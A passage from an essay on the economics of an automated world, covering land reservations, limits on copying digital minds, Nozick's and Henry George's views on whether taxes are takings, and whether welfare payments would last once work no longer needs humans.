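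The reservation could be small. At 620 square meters of grain land per person, 8.2 billion people need about 4 percent of the world's land. Keeping machines off that land costs the rent they would have paid for it. The lost rent is about 0.2 percent of output if land earns 5 percent of all income, and under 4 percent even if land earns 91 percent. Land for homes, vegetables and bad harvests might double or triple these figures.

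Most good land already has an owner, so giving it to the landless would mean buying it or taking it. Public land is an exception. The US government owns about 28 percent of the country's land, or roughly 7,600 square meters per American, though much of it is desert or mountain. It could reserve the usable parts without buying or taking private land.

Korinek and Stiglitz also suggest paying people an income that rises with the prices of land and energy, which would let fields go to their most profitable use. But officials would have to measure those prices honestly for as long as people depended on the payments, and that is harder to check than whether a field is still being farmed.

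### Limits on copying

Payments to everyone stay affordable only if the number of recipients grows slowly. Shulman and Bostrom (2020) write in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* that if humans and outdated digital minds both needed help to survive while digital minds kept being copied, their claims to transfers would become "effectively insatiable".

In the invented economy with 100 humans, once copying stops, workers earn $3,000 a year and landowners collect $30 million in rent. If none of the humans owns land, raising each one's income to $10,000 costs $700,000 a year, about 2 percent of the rent. If the government instead taxed away all the rent and divided it equally among humans and digital minds, each copy would bring in a payment as well as a wage, so copying would continue until the two together fell to $3,000. There would then be 40,000 workers, and the humans among them would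 starve even though the economy produced twice as much.

A government could prevent this by capping the number of digital minds, but to keep wages at $10,000 without transfers, it would have to allow no more than 800, and output would be $18 million instead of $60 million. It would be far cheaper to allow copying but limit who can claim payments. For example, the law could require anyone who makes a copy to set aside enough capital to support it. If a copy costs $3,000 a year to run, that would be $60,000 at a 5 percent return. Copying would slow, and no digital mind would be left without support. Like a capital tax, this rule would work only if copiers couldn't move to a country that didn't have it.

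It would also be hard to justify paying a dividend to humans but not to digital minds if the digital minds were conscious. Shulman and Bostrom argue that the interests of such minds would matter in their own right. They suggest that if the energy that keeps one human alive for a month could sustain ten digital minds for a year, this would be a powerful argument for favoring the digital minds when energy is scarce. They warn that ignoring these interests could be a moral catastrophe and that respecting them naively could be disastrous for humanity. Requiring creators to provide for their copies avoids part of this conflict, but it doesn't justify paying a dividend only to humans.

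### Whether taxes are takings

People who own nothing need transfers, and most transfers depend on taxes. The law in most countries treats a general tax as compatible with secure property. Some libertarians disagree, because the government takes the money without the owner's consent.

The philosopher Robert Nozick made the best-known case for this view in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). He argued that people are entitled to what they acquired fairly, either by claiming something nobody owned or by receiving it from an owner who freely gave or sold it. In his example, a million basketball fans each pay an extra 25 cents to watch Wilt Chamberlain play, which makes him $250,000 richer. The fans chose to pay, so it is hard to say who was wronged by the new inequality. Nozick thought that keeping wealth equal would require constant interference with such choices, and that taxing wages was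 "on a par with forced labor".

His argument applies to an AI company that grew rich by selling things people wanted. Libertarians could add that a strict rule against taking property would also protect human landowners if digital minds outvoted them. The comparison with forced labor is less convincing for rent, since the landlord does no work to earn it.

Nozick's own theory also limits what owners may claim. John Locke wrote that a person could come to own unowned land by working it, at least where there was "enough, and as good, left in common for others". Nozick took this to mean that claiming something from the commons must not leave others worse off than if they could still use it freely, unless the owner compensates them. So nobody may claim the only waterhole in a desert and charge whatever he likes, and an owner may not do so either if every other waterhole dries up. But someone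 who invents a drug from common chemicals may refuse to sell it, because the sick are no worse off than if the drug had never existed.

The landless worker who earns 200 grams of rice a day and can't afford to rent a field could grow her own grain on 620 square meters if land had no owners. Private ownership of all the land has left her worse off, so on Nozick's reading the owners owe her compensation. The grain she could have grown is worth about $50 a year at today's prices. Paying that to everyone in the world would cost about $400 billion a year, or 0.2 percent of output, and the payment would have to rise with the price of grain.

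So a strict libertarian can support payments that keep people alive, but not payments that make them comfortable. Nozick didn't expect markets to violate the condition, because he thought private property made people much better off than they would be without it. His view is plausible while wages buy more than a person could grow alone, but it fails if they don't. The condition also doesn't help a worker who has enough land but loses a good job to a machine.

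Followers of the nineteenth-century economist Henry George go further and hold that the value of bare land belongs equally to everyone, since nobody made it, so a land tax only collects what owners owe everyone else. Alaska's dividend is easy to defend in the same way, because it began with royalties on oil that the state owned. Resources that nobody has claimed yet are the easiest case. Governments could let companies collect sunlight in space if a tiny fraction of the energy, or its value, went to people on Earth, and this would take nothing from any existing owner.

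Korinek and Stiglitz instead defend taxes by comparing them to insurance. If people could have bought insurance before they knew whether they would be workers or inventors, the winners from AI would now be paying the losers, and nobody would call the payments theft. Such insurance was never available, partly because nobody could describe AI precisely enough before it existed, and workers who tried to buy it now would face high premiums. Korinek and Stiglitz therefore see redistribution as a substitute for the missing insurance market. A libertarian can reply that people aren't bound by an agreement they never made. That is a fair point about consent, but it leaves workers with no way to get the insurance.

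### Whether the payments would last

Barnett and colleagues are optimistic about future welfare spending. They note that social spending in developed countries has risen from single-digit percentages of GDP in the early twentieth century to between 15 and 35 percent, and that it supports people for whom work is hardest and least useful, such as the elderly. They calculate that if American GDP and tax revenue grew tenfold, the government could lower the retirement age to 18 and pay each adult over $150,000 a year. They also argue that the rich would have blocked redistribution long ago if they could. They compare humans after automation to the citizens of Qatar, where migrants make up about 94 percent of the workforce and citizens can retire at 50 with a minimum pension of more than $5,700 a month.

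Trammell and Ho describe the opposite worry, that democracy and welfare spending grew because industry needed workers. Employers wanted literate workers, who could organize and strike because they lived close together in cities. If machines do all the work, a strike would hurt no one. Trammell and Ho think this worry may be too fatalistic, because developed countries already support many people whose labor has little market value. They add that each rich taxpayer helps pay for a legal system that stops the others from cheating, and they see no reason this arrangement must end.

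The example of the elderly is weaker evidence than it looks, because pensioners worked for decades before they retired, and support for them may still rest partly on the value of labor. Qatar is a better test, because its citizens live largely on gas revenue rather than on their own work. But the migrants who do most of the work there are not eligible for most of the benefits, so who gets the money depends on who controls the state. Equatorial Guinea became rich from oil, but most of its people stayed poor under a dictator. Norway and Alaska had elected governments and independent courts before their oil money arrived.

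These are only a few cases, but they suggest that it matters who controls the state when the wealth appears. That is a reason to set up funds and legal guarantees while governments still need workers. The form of the guarantee also matters. Alaska's constitution prevents legislators from spending the fund's principal, and the fund has kept growing, but the constitution doesn't protect the dividend, which legislators have cut.
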